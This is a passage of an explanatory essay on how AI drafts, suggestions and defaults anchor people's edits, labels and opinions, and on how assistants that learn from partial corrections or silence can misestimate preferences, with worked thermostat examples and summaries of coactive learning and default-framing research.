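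Giving the AI more input reduced these changes but did not eliminate them. Across the 20 measures with a 0–100 scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the AI had only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. When the AI had the full paragraph, the average change was 6.0 if it was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it.

The AI raised the apparent confidence of hesitant writers far more than that of confident ones. Writers at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained 2.6. A system that learned about these people only from their final paragraphs would underestimate how much they differ and miss most of the hesitation.

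### Failing to correct, or liking it better

Someone who keeps an AI's paragraph may have failed to correct it or found it better than their own, and there is evidence for both explanations.

These writers had already finished a paragraph of their own, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. Röttger and colleagues asked those who preferred the AI paragraph why, and 52 per cent of them (about a third of all cases) said that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Many people find it hard to put a political view into words, and a fluent statement of it may come closer to what they think than their own attempt, in which case they were right not to edit it.

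Röttger and colleagues compared readers' ratings of the writers with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves, such as how confident they were. AI assistance made the readers' ratings less accurate. If the AI paragraphs had expressed the writers' views better, the ratings should have become more accurate. This is the study's best evidence of under-correction, because the standard is what writers said about themselves rather than their own paragraphs, which might have undersold them. The result is an average, so some writers may still have come across more accurately with the AI's help.

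A second study, with 669 new writers, tested whether people are unaware of what AI does to their writing. Before editing, and again before choosing a paragraph, some writers had to acknowledge a pop-up warning that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Others read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, a third group read both messages, and a fourth read neither. No message reliably changed how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred. Without a message, writers edited 23.1 per cent of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8 per cent of them.

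Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference for AI text. This is convincing if ignorance means not knowing that such changes can happen. But people were warned what to look for without being shown where it was in the text. A writer who knows that AI tends to exaggerate may still miss it in the paragraph on the screen, where the average exaggeration is under five points out of 100.

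In a third study, with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues tried to make the AI exaggerate less. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect. Exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 3.4 when the researchers generated several paragraphs and used a model trained on the earlier ratings to pick the one likely to seem closest in stance to the writer's own text. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph less often, in 48.8 per cent of cases rather than 58.9. The more moderate paragraphs also seemed less clear, less confident and less knowledgeable. Readers tend to associate these qualities with a more extreme stance, so a writer who wants to sound confident may have to accept sounding more extreme.

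This trade-off supports the view that people liked the AI text better, but it doesn't fully explain why they edited so little. Someone who liked a paragraph but found one sentence too strong could have softened that sentence and kept the rest. Perhaps they imagined the softer version and thought it sounded feeble. Or perhaps they found it easier to choose between two finished paragraphs than to go through one line by line. In either case, choosing the AI paragraph shows that the writer liked it better overall, but not that they agreed with every sentence they left unchanged.

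The writers had nothing at stake in these paragraphs, and people might edit more carefully if a job or a friendship depended on the result. But the errors they leave in can affect other people. In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions 1.41 points more than the writers' unaided paragraphs did. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and not significant where it had changed this least. Readers also trusted AI-assisted writers with more real money, giving them an average of 1.56p more out of 20p.

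### Labels that depend on judgement

People who label text or video for research often have to rely on their own judgement because there is no answer to look up. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people recruited online label excerpts from recorded community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from New Yorkers talking about health and vaccination during the pandemic, and annotators chose from 20 themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. The others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either listed below the excerpt or highlighted in the form.

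Without help, a majority of annotators chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. With the suggestions on screen, a majority chose between 81 and 87 per cent, whether or not the screen disclosed that they came from an AI. Highlighting the suggested labels in the form, which comes closest to a committed guess, produced the most unanimity. All five annotators unanimously chose 38 per cent of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8 per cent when they worked unaided.

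Researchers often use human labels as the standard for judging a model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong labels and missing ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when scored against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the annotators' labels. When Schroeder and colleagues repeated this with another model, Llama, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

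The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Unaided annotators found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, which made it the least common reason people gave for their vaccine decisions. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19, which put it level with the second most common reason.

This could be an improvement. With 20 themes to remember, unaided annotators may have overlooked some they would have recognized if prompted. The people who saw suggestions spent just as long on each excerpt and failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so they weren't just clicking through. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people, which suggests that the two models share an interpretation of the themes that people don't start with. If so, the annotators were adopting the models'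 interpretation as well as being reminded of themes they would have chosen themselves. Without an answer key, the experiment can't show how much each effect contributed.

### Heavy editing inside the AI's structure

The political writers and the New York annotators mostly accepted what they were shown. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) suggests that people who edit a lot may be influenced too. In the study, 18 volunteers marked events in surveillance-style videos, deciding when each event began and ended, what it was and whether it was normal. Each person labelled ten videos, five of which a model had already divided into labelled segments. These segments stayed as they were unless the person changed them.

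The volunteers changed most of them, and often in more than one way:

| What annotators did with the model's segments | Share of segments |
|---|---|
| Kept them unchanged | 24% |
| Moved the start or end | 65% |
| Split or merged them | 57% |
| Changed the label | 50% |
| Deleted them | 0% |

On average, though, people moved the start of a segment by only 1.4 seconds and the end by 1.1. The end times chosen by people who saw the model's segments were also about 40 per cent less spread out than those chosen by people who worked from the raw video. They disagreed almost as much about what the events were, and more about how many segments there should be. The suggestions therefore seem to have influenced the timing more than the interpretation.

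Gutiérrez and colleagues describe the segments as an editable scaffold that saved people time (23 per cent on average). They also caution that active editing doesn't rule out anchoring, because people may have adjusted the model's segments without considering how they would have divided the video themselves. Nobody deleted any segments, which fits this explanation but could also mean that the model rarely marked something that wasn't there. The study was a small pilot and can't settle which explanation is right.

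Judged by the number of edits they made, these volunteers would look like thorough correctors. If we took their edits at face value, they would also seem to have considered and approved whatever parts of the model's structure remained after so much editing.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the editor's preference is clear. A user wants an encyclopedia article about hot dogs summarized in a style suited to young children. The assistant wrongly infers that the user likes a question-and-answer style, so it writes the summary under headings such as "What is a hot dog?" Asked to edit this draft, the user calls the food "yummy" and simplifies the sentences but keeps all four questions. When the same user summarizes the article from scratch, they write two short paragraphs in a childlike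 style with no questions.

The paper's "user" was GPT-4o, a language model given a description of the style it should prefer. One exchange with a simulated user is little evidence of how often real people do the same, and someone who disliked the questions might well have deleted them. But the example shows how an assistant could take its own mistake as confirmation. It guessed that the user liked questions and answers, and the final text contains them. If it compared the draft with the edited version, it would learn about the childlike words but find nothing wrong with the format.

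This influence was one reason Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues removed editing from their test of writing assistants. In their version, the assistant and the simulated user each write the whole text separately, so the assistant's draft can't affect the user's writing. The assistant then learns by comparing the two texts. A real person, however, would have to do all the work the assistant was supposed to save.

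### Answers that people never gave

In the cases so far, the AI's draft misrepresented the person's opinion to some degree, but the opinion itself stayed fixed. The draft could also change the opinion. If it does, the person can correct the draft until it matches what they now think and still end up with a view they would not have reached alone.

Psychologists can test this by, in effect, planting an error in a person's own answers. In the original 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people looked at pairs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenters then sometimes showed them the rejected face as if it were the one they had chosen. People often didn't notice and readily explained why they preferred it. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

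People can also miss changes to opinions they consider important. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of people's answers about moral issues, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of two reversals. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish general election. Participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes.

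*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) measured what happens to people's opinions after their answers have been altered. In the first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university rated their agreement with 12 political statements by marking a line on a tablet. The experimenter then went back over four of their answers with them. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a policy now appeared to disagree. People could change any of the four answers by pressing a button next to it.

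Participants corrected 48 per cent of the altered answers. About a third corrected neither of their two altered answers, and 28 per cent corrected both. Participants were most likely to correct an answer when their original opinion had been both strong and confident. They rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

| Shift towards the false answer | Minutes later | A week later |
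|---|---|---|
| All altered answers, compared with unaltered ones | 12.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Accepted answers, compared with corrected ones | 21.6 points | 13.3 points |
| Share of accepted answers where people changed sides | 73% | 41% |

The first row is the most reliable evidence that the false answers caused the shift, because the software picked at random which answers to alter. The other two rows compare accepted answers with corrected ones, and people may have accepted changes mainly to opinions they held loosely. Some switching also happens without an accepted change, since about one in ten of the corrected and unaltered answers changed sides too. Still, 41 per cent a week later is a large difference. In an experiment with faces that Strandberg and colleagues cite, a similar effect had disappeared after a week.

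Half of the participants also had to explain each answer to the experimenter. When they accepted an altered answer, they gave reasons for a view they had never expressed, which added nearly 10 points to the shift measured minutes later. A second experiment, with 232 people, replicated these results. In it, people who did well on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more of the altered answers, but people more involved in politics did not. *Depolarizing American voters*, which reports a similar experiment in the United States, suggests that people infer their attitudes from the answers they seem to have given.

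The participants in these experiments believed that the altered answers were their own, whereas someone editing an AI draft knows that the assistant wrote it. A closer parallel would be an assistant that stores a wrong guess and later displays it as the person's choice, such as a heating app that lists 23 degrees as "your preferred temperature". Asking the person why they like 23 might be a bad way to check the guess, because if they don't notice the mistake, giving reasons could convince them that they do like it.

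A related problem can occur when companies collect preferences to train AI models. Annotators pick the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators don't notice when researchers swap the response they preferred for the other one. It also finds that reward models learn from the unstable labels with no visible change in the usual quality measures.

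### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Other experiments do not deceive participants about who wrote what. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested continuations whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second, and they could accept its suggestions one word at a time. The researchers set the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, even when the writer was arguing the opposite.

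*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who wrote with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. In a survey after the task, they were also significantly more likely to say they shared the assistant's opinion. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for people's opinions straight after the writing, to make them less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

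Newer experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, published in March 2026, measured the change of opinion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, then rated their views from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). Those who had seen biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who had not. Roughly three-quarters of the people with an AI assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warnings didn't prevent the shift, whether people read them before or after writing.

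Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that people who write with the AI in effect write the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe. The suggestions had a stronger effect than arguments written in advance, which supports this explanation. But according to Science News, the shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading the suggestions, or perhaps arguing against them, must have been enough to influence them.

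The people who accepted none of the suggestions are the hardest case for an assistant that learns from corrections. Their record contains only rejected suggestions and text they typed themselves, so it looks like an independent statement of what they think. Neither the number of edits nor the final text would show that the assistant had influenced them.

These assistants were much more one-sided than an ordinary one, because the researchers wanted to see how much influence was possible. An assistant trying to guess the user's own view should usually favor one side less strongly, and often the side the user already leans toward. The suggestions also entered the text only if people accepted them, so they weren't committed guesses. Nobody has measured whether editing a complete draft changes people's opinions more or less than writing with suggestions does.

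This leaves a third explanation for why some political writers said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better than the one they wrote themselves. They had rated their agreement before they saw the AI paragraph. If reading it made some of them more certain, it did reflect those writers' opinions better by the time they answered, and they had nothing to correct.

Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. Writing first gives a person something to compare the AI's draft with and may protect the opinion itself, but it doesn't ensure that they will correct the draft. Every writer in the study by Röttger and colleagues had written down their own thoughts first, and they still left 77 per cent of the AI's paragraphs unchanged.

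## What under-correction does to the reward estimate

Suppose an assistant sets the heating to 23 degrees as a guess, and the person prefers 18. If the person corrects it with an adjustment weight (k) of 0.6, they leave it at 23 + 0.6 × (18 − 23) = 20. If the assistant takes 20 as the person's preference, its estimate is 2 degrees too high. The remaining error is (1 − k) times the original error, so for any k between 0 and 1 the estimate errs towards the assistant's own guess.

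Collecting data from more people doesn't remove this error. Suppose the assistant sets the heating to 23 degrees for two people, one who wants 18 and one who wants 22. They turn it down only part of the way, to 20 and 22.4, so the assistant records a difference of 2.4 degrees between them when the real difference is 4. Thousands of such records would still make people's preferences look more alike, and closer to 23, than they are.

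### Correcting again the next day

Repeated rounds of correction can reduce the error, even though adding more people can't. If the assistant sets 20 the next morning and the person corrects it with the same k, they leave it at 18.8, and the day after that at 18.32. The error falls from 5 degrees to 2, then 0.8, then 0.32. The literal reading is wrong every day, but it does little lasting harm because each corrected setting becomes the starting point for the next correction.

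Misra and colleagues proved a similar result for edited text. Suppose that, whatever draft people receive, they have at least a 20 per cent chance of turning it into the best possible text. If each edited version becomes the next draft, every round closes at least 20 per cent of the gap between the texts produced and the ideal ones. After ten rounds, at most 11 per cent of the gap remains. This explains why their guarantee for imitating a fixed set of edits includes an error that more data can't remove. From a thousand records of people turning 23 down to 20, an assistant would learn only to choose 20. It would need a new round starting from 20 to find out that some of them want it cooler still.

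The result depends on the person having some chance of reaching the best text from every draft, which someone who ignores small errors does not have. Suppose they adjust the dial only when the room is more than 2.5 degrees off. They turn 23 down to 20 on the first day, but 20 is only 2 degrees off, so they leave it there on every later day. The theory that people stop adjusting at the first acceptable value predicts the same thing, because someone who finds anything from 16 to 20 acceptable has no reason to change 20. The final setting also depends on where the assistant started. If it had started at 15, the same person would have turned the heating up to 16.8 and left it there.

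Meanwhile, an assistant that counts silence as approval becomes more and more certain. Under the choice formula with the same numbers as before, where reward falls with the square of the distance and β is one half, someone who wants 20 is about 7.4 times as likely to leave the dial at 20 as someone who wants 18. If the assistant starts with even odds, one day without a change raises its belief in 20 to 88 per cent, and three days raise it to 99.8 per cent. After a week the odds are over a million to one, and the estimate is still 2 degrees off. The person would then have to set 18 on seven days to bring the assistant back to even odds.

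### What one silence is worth

The assistant in that example assumed that a person who disliked the setting would probably change it. A better model allows for the pull of the default. Let the chance that a person keeps a guess be

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(v + b)</sup>)

This is the *logistic function* of v + b, which turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 per cent. Here v is +1 when the guess is right and −1 when it is wrong, and b is the pull of the default. The table compares a person who feels no pull with one who feels a strong pull. In both cases, the assistant starts out thinking its guess is as likely to be right as wrong.

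| | No pull (b = 0) | Strong pull (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping a right guess | 73% | 95% |
| Chance of keeping a wrong guess | 27% | 73% |
| Belief in the guess after the person keeps it | 73% | 57% |
| Odds against the guess after the person overrides it | 2.7 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |

When people feel a strong pull to keep the assistant's guess, they keep most wrong guesses as well as nearly all right ones, so a kept guess should barely change what the assistant believes. An override is stronger evidence than it would be without the pull, because the person had to overcome the pull. Without a pull, one acceptance and one override cancel out. With b at 2, it takes seven independent acceptances to outweigh one override. As b grows further, the evidence from an acceptance approaches zero, while the evidence from an override levels off at about 7.4 to 1.

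The stronger evidence from overrides doesn't make up for the weaker evidence from acceptances, because overrides also become rarer. In this example, people override half of all guesses without the pull and 16 per cent when it is strong. The assistant learns an average of 0.16 bits per guess without the pull and 0.07 with a strong pull, where one bit is the information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

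The numbers for v and b are illustrative, and a real assistant would need a different b for different kinds of mistake. For example, the online reviewers of emissions figures caught most misread digits but missed most figures that broke the reporting rules. When they left a figure uncorrected, that was reasonable evidence that its digits matched the table, but very little evidence that it belonged in the report.

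A system can also go wrong by treating a lack of edits as a sign of quality when it chooses between models. Misra and colleagues trained several models on the same edits, then let an algorithm pick among them during use, favouring whichever had needed the least editing so far. Of the methods they compared, this one had the smallest worst-case shortfall. But the simulated users always edited until the text met every preference on their list. With people who overlook errors, the same algorithm would favour a model that makes hard-to-spot errors over one that makes as many obvious ones.

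### The same silence, day after day

Ten days of keeping the guess count as ten separate pieces of evidence only if the person makes a fresh decision each day. Multiplying that evidence together gives odds of 14 to 1 in favour of the guess when b is 2, or 22,000 to 1 if the assistant wrongly assumes b is 0. But people who leave a setting alone usually have a reason that lasts from one day to the next. They may never have found the control, or they may have decided on the first evening that the assistant probably knew best.

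Suppose we change the model so that half of all people never touch the heating, and the other half decide afresh each day with no pull from the default. Starting from even odds, the assistant's belief in its guess should rise to 59 per cent after two days without a change, then fall to 51 per cent after ten. It falls because people who decide afresh sometimes change even a right guess. After ten days without a change, the person almost certainly belongs to the half who never touch the heating, and their silence carries no information about whether the guess was right. If people who decide afresh never changed a right guess, the belief would keep rising but level off at 67 per cent.

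Jeon and colleagues treat giving one kind of feedback as a decision not to give another. Their approach therefore needs evidence that the person made a decision at all. Someone who opens the heating app to change the bedroom setting and leaves the living room alone has probably at least seen the living-room setting, so leaving it unchanged is stronger evidence of a decision than not opening the app for a month.

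Repetition is also weak evidence of a preference when the assistant's actions determine what the person gets to experience. Chan and colleagues proved that the person and the assistant can get permanently stuck on a poor choice. In their example, a person chooses repeatedly between an option whose payoff they know and one they can learn about only by trying it. They ask for whichever has looked better so far, and the robot carries out whichever they have asked for most often. A bad first experience can make the unknown option look worse than it is. Once the person asks for the known option and the robot also picks it, the person learns nothing new about the alternative. Neither ever switches, and the person's requests look to the robot like a perfectly consistent preference.

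Chan and colleagues also simulated a robot that inferred payoffs from a learner's first five choices. They tried five ways a person might learn. For three of them, a robot that assumed the person already knew what they wanted ended up with a worse estimate of the payoffs than it had before observing anything.

### When partial corrections are enough

A system can avoid much of this trouble by treating a correction only as an improvement on its guess. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced coactive learning, which is based on this idea, for systems such as search engines. In each round, the system presents an option, such as a ranked list of pages, and the person returns a better one, which need not be the best. The system then adds the features of the corrected option to its weights and subtracts those of its own option, which is the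 same rule used by the robot arm that learned from pushes.

To say how good the corrections are, Shivaswamy and Joachims compare the improvement the person made with the improvement that was possible. Feedback is *α-informative* if, in every round,

improvement made ≥ α × improvement possible − ξ

Here α is greater than 0 and at most 1, and ξ (xi) is the *slack*, the amount by which that round's feedback falls short of the standard. If the slack is always zero, the person makes up at least a fraction α of the shortfall every time.

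For the thermostat, let the loss be the square of the distance from 18. At 23 the loss is 25 and at 20 it is 4, so the first correction removes 21 of the 25 and α is 0.84. A person with a constant k of 0.6 removes the same fraction of the loss every day, so the slack is zero.

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the system's performance by its *regret*, which is how much worse its options were than the best ones, averaged over T rounds. They proved that

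average regret ≤ (sum of all slack) / (αT) + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the largest possible length of an option's list of features and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the person's true list of weights. The system doesn't need to know α.

The system always presents the option that scores highest under its learned weights, so the person's corrected option can't score higher under those weights. Each update therefore adds at most 4R² to the squared length of the learned weights, and after T rounds their length is at most 2R√T. Each update also increases the dot product of the learned and true weights by exactly the improvement the person made, so this dot product equals the total improvement over all rounds. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2R‖w\*‖√T, and the average improvement per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the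 person always makes up at least the fraction α of the shortfall, the average shortfall must shrink towards zero as well.

Partial corrections therefore only slow the learning. Without slack, the bound depends on α√T, so if α is halved, the system needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. In practice the slowdown may be smaller. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users of a search engine, cutting α from 1 to 0.1 raised the regret by much less than a factor of ten, because many corrections were better than the minimum.

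Missed corrections can do permanent damage. When the person ignores a setting of 20, they make no improvement although an improvement of 4 was possible, so the slack is 0.84 × 4 = 3.36 on every such day. Divided by α, that adds 4 to the bound in each round, which is exactly the loss the person continues to suffer, and more rounds don't remove it. The update rule does have one advantage over the literal reading, because silence leaves the weights unchanged and so doesn't make the system more confident in its wrong estimate.

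Whether a missed correction does lasting harm depends on why the person missed it. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that the guarantee still holds on average if the feedback meets the standard on average. Someone who fails to notice the temperature on a random half of days, and otherwise corrects it with a k of 0.6, has an α of 0.42. An error persists if it is too small or too obscure for anyone to notice; otherwise, missed corrections only delay its removal.

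The bound shows how these quantities trade off, but it poorly predicts how long learning takes. For the thermostat, it guarantees an average loss below one squared degree only after decades of daily corrections. When the person's k stays at 0.6, the literal assistant reaches that level in 30 days.

### Do people's corrections meet the standard?

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the main assumption, that people return something better, on data from 16 students who had each used Google to answer ten questions. The students hadn't reordered any results, so the researchers inferred a corrected ranking by moving every page a student clicked while working on a question to the top of the first list of results. Five assessors separately judged how relevant the pages were. By their judgments, the inferred ranking was better than Google's in about 60 per cent of cases and worse in about 10 per cent.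 The results held up when the researchers showed some students the top ten results in reverse order, or with the first two swapped.

In most of the remaining 30 per cent, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the inferred ranking was the same as the original. Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that a system can easily detect these cases and drop them. That is sensible, though it discards any evidence in the lack of a correction. The students were also looking for answers to set questions, and other people judged the relevance of the results. Like the robot studies with assigned paths, the study is therefore better evidence of whether people can improve a result than of whether they correct it to their own taste.

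*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) compared the two readings of a correction on robots doing household chores and grocery checkout tasks. One method treated each corrected path as an improvement, and the other treated it as the best possible path. The researchers used expert ratings of thousands of paths to score each method's top choice, with 1 as the highest score. The table gives averages over 20 rounds of feedback.

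| How the robot chose its path | Grocery checkout | Household chores |
|---|---|---|
| It treated corrections as improvements | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| It treated corrections as the best possible | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| It ignored preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |

At the checkout, the literal method was hardly better than learning nothing. Jain and colleagues explain that it treats each path in a series of gradually better ones as the best, so it accumulates contradictory examples. The two methods also updated their weights differently, which may account for some of the gap.

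In a small user study, five people trained one of the robots on ten tasks, giving feedback on each until they were satisfied. They then rated the final paths 3.8 out of 5 on average. Some people never give a 5, and the robot may not have had a better path to offer. But a robot that assumed a path was perfect once the feedback stopped would have overestimated how much these people liked it.

Coactive learning also assumes that features visible to the system can express what makes the corrected version better. The clinicians' edits that Jeong and colleagues studied often violate this assumption because they add facts the software had no access to. The more of these edits the researchers removed before training, the more faithful the models' summaries became to the records.

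### When the pull runs the other way

If an assistant proposes a change and waits for an answer, the default is to leave everything as it was, so the assistant's guess takes effect only if the user accepts it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) study this situation in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* and argue that people often turn down a good proposal because checking it is too much work. A programmer may accept a small patch but refuse a rewrite of the whole codebase, even if the rewrite would be better.

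In their model, the chance that a person accepts is the logistic function of

κ × (gain in value − ρ × cost of checking)

where κ (kappa) describes how decisively the person responds, ρ (rho) describes how much the work of checking puts them off, and the cost of checking grows with the size of the change. This has the same form as v + b, except that b is now negative and becomes more so as the proposal gets bigger. In the example that Zhu and colleagues use as an illustration, κ is 1, ρ is one half, the gain equals the size of the change and the cost of checking is its square. A change of size 1 has a 62 per cent chance of acceptance. A change of size 3 would be worth three times as much to the person, but has an 18 per cent chance. At size 4, the chance is below 2 per cent. An assistant that read these refusals literally would conclude that the person most disliked the changes that would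 have helped them most.

If the pull is equally strong in the opposite direction (b = −2), acceptance becomes stronger evidence than refusal, the reverse of the earlier table. An acceptance raises the assistant's belief in its guess from 50 to 85 per cent, while a refusal lowers it only to 43 per cent. Refusals can still be useful for learning about the person. Zhu and colleagues prove that the proposals that reveal most about ρ are ones the person will probably reject, so an assistant that offers only what people readily accept never finds out how much checking they are willing to do. In their example, the most informative proposal has only about a 17 per cent chance of acceptance.

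In simulations, an assistant that plans around this had five proposals to reach the goal a user had in mind. When checking took a lot of effort, it succeeded in 51.5 per cent of runs. Two assistants that took this effort into account but planned only one step ahead succeeded in 21.5 and 20 per cent, and one that proposed whatever seemed most valuable never succeeded. When checking took less effort, the new assistant had no advantage. The conditions were favourable because the simulated users followed the same model that the assistant used to interpret them, and nobody has yet estimated ρ for real users of such a system.

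Zhu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves things as they were. Once an assistant has already acted, though, a person who is reluctant to check its work is more likely to leave the change in place. A programmer who would have refused a 40-file rewrite because it was too much to read may keep it for the same reason if the assistant has already made it. The same person's response to the same change is then recorded as an approval instead of a rejection. This suggests that when an assistant acts on a guess, the person's silence is the weakest evidence of approval when the assistant has done a lot at once.

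Which response is easiest also depends on the situation. When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, users nearly always give it, even though the command won't run if they do nothing. Refusing stops the work they wanted done, and one keystroke lets it continue, so users probably lean towards approving. To work out which way b points, an assistant has to consider both which response takes the least effort and what happens if nobody responds.

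### A person who would rather wait

All of these calculations assume that the person reacts to the current setting without thinking about what the assistant will learn. The damage could be smaller if people corrected partly to teach the assistant. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an assistance game in which such teaching makes a large difference.

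In their game, a person and a robot cook together, and only the person knows the recipe. At each step, each of them can prepare one ingredient or wait. They get a reward of 1 if they complete the right dish and nothing otherwise. In one version, the dish is either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat, which both dishes need. Under the best joint strategy, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting makes no progress on the sandwich, but the robot can infer from it which dish to make, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

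Doing nothing is excellent evidence here because both players understand it as a choice. But if someone who wanted soup waited out of inertia, the inference would fail and they would get a sandwich.

Malik and colleagues tested a bias of this kind by giving the simulated person an extra reward of 0.25 each time they waited. They also varied the person's reliability across five levels, from perfectly rational to often mistaken, and paired each version with robots that expected various kinds of behaviour. The pairs succeeded much more often when the person chose moves to inform the robot, and the person's flaws then made less difference. In a simpler version without the waiting bias, people who taught the robot got the right dish 94 per cent of the time if they were rational and 91 per cent if they were error-prone. Among people who just cooked, the figures were 70 and 41 per cent.

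A likely reason is that a person who thinks about what the robot will do next knows what they could lose through an uninformative wait. Giving up a dish worth 1 for a bonus of 0.25 would leave them worse off. A larger bonus or a smaller prize could reverse this. The person who leaves the heating at 20 is in that situation, since getting up is a nuisance and the benefit is only 2 degrees. They may also not realize that the assistant will take their staying in the chair as an instruction to set 20 tomorrow.

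Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. One was designed to expect teaching, and the other only observed them. With two to four possible recipes, the robots did about equally well, but with five, the one that expected teaching was much more successful. Several participants said they behaved much the same with both, and one described picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. That is encouraging, but the participants knew which robot expected to learn from them, most had a technical background, and each game lasted only two moves. Users have much less reason to think of themselves as teaching a thermostat that learns from them for months without drawing attention to it.

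## Varying the guess to separate preferences from its influence

An assistant can vary its guesses and see how far people's final choices follow them, which helps because people may not correct it with its learning in mind. Economists have worked out what this reveals in the simplest case, where people have two options and either can be the default. The method in Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018) works even if each person chooses only once, so nobody can see what they would have chosen under the other default.

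Their main example is an internet company that wants to use customers' data to target advertising. Suppose the company randomly chooses which customers have to opt in and which have to opt out, and 40 per cent of the first group share their data, compared with 65 per cent of the second. If each figure is read as the percentage of customers who want to share their data, the two are inconsistent.

Goldin and Reck treat the default as a *frame*, which is a feature of the way the company presents a choice. A frame affects what people choose but not what they prefer. A *consistent chooser* would choose the same option whichever one was the default. We assume for now that making an option the default can lead people to choose it but never to avoid it.

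The 40 per cent who opted in acted against the default. They would also have shared if sharing had been the default, so 40 per cent of customers consistently share. In the other group, 35 per cent opted out, and by the same reasoning they would have refused under either default. Together, 75 per cent of customers are consistent choosers, and 40/75, or 53 per cent, of these prefer to share. The remaining 25 per cent follow whichever default they get. The proportion of all customers who want to share is therefore between 40 per cent, if none of this remaining group wants to, and 65 per cent, if all of them do.

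Only people who go against the default reveal their preferences, because the default can't explain their choice. When customers have to opt out to avoid sharing their data, 65 of every 100 share it. Of those 65, 40 would have shared it anyway and 25 did so only because of the default, but the company can't tell the two groups apart from its records.

### Four assumptions

The calculation works only if the default doesn't change people's preferences. Goldin and Reck's counterexample is someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season isn't a frame, because it changes what the person wants, and averaging over seasons would not reveal a "true" preference. A default that people take as advice may also change what they want. In *Default as advice?* (2021), 1,076 Dutch respondents made hypothetical choices about their pension funds' investments. Preselecting an option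 raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points, and by 11 to 22 points when the preselection carried no implied advice. Most of the effect therefore remained, but an assistant's guess looks more like advice than a preselected option does.

The default each person gets must also be unrelated to what they would choose. This rule is broken if an assistant guesses 23 degrees for people who seem to like warmth and 18 for everyone else. The first group's higher settings would partly reflect their tastes, but the calculation would attribute the whole difference to the guess.

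A third assumption is that consistent choosers prefer what they choose. Someone who misunderstands what "sharing data" covers may make the same mistake under both defaults, and the method will count that mistake as a preference. The method can remove only the influence of the feature that the company varied.

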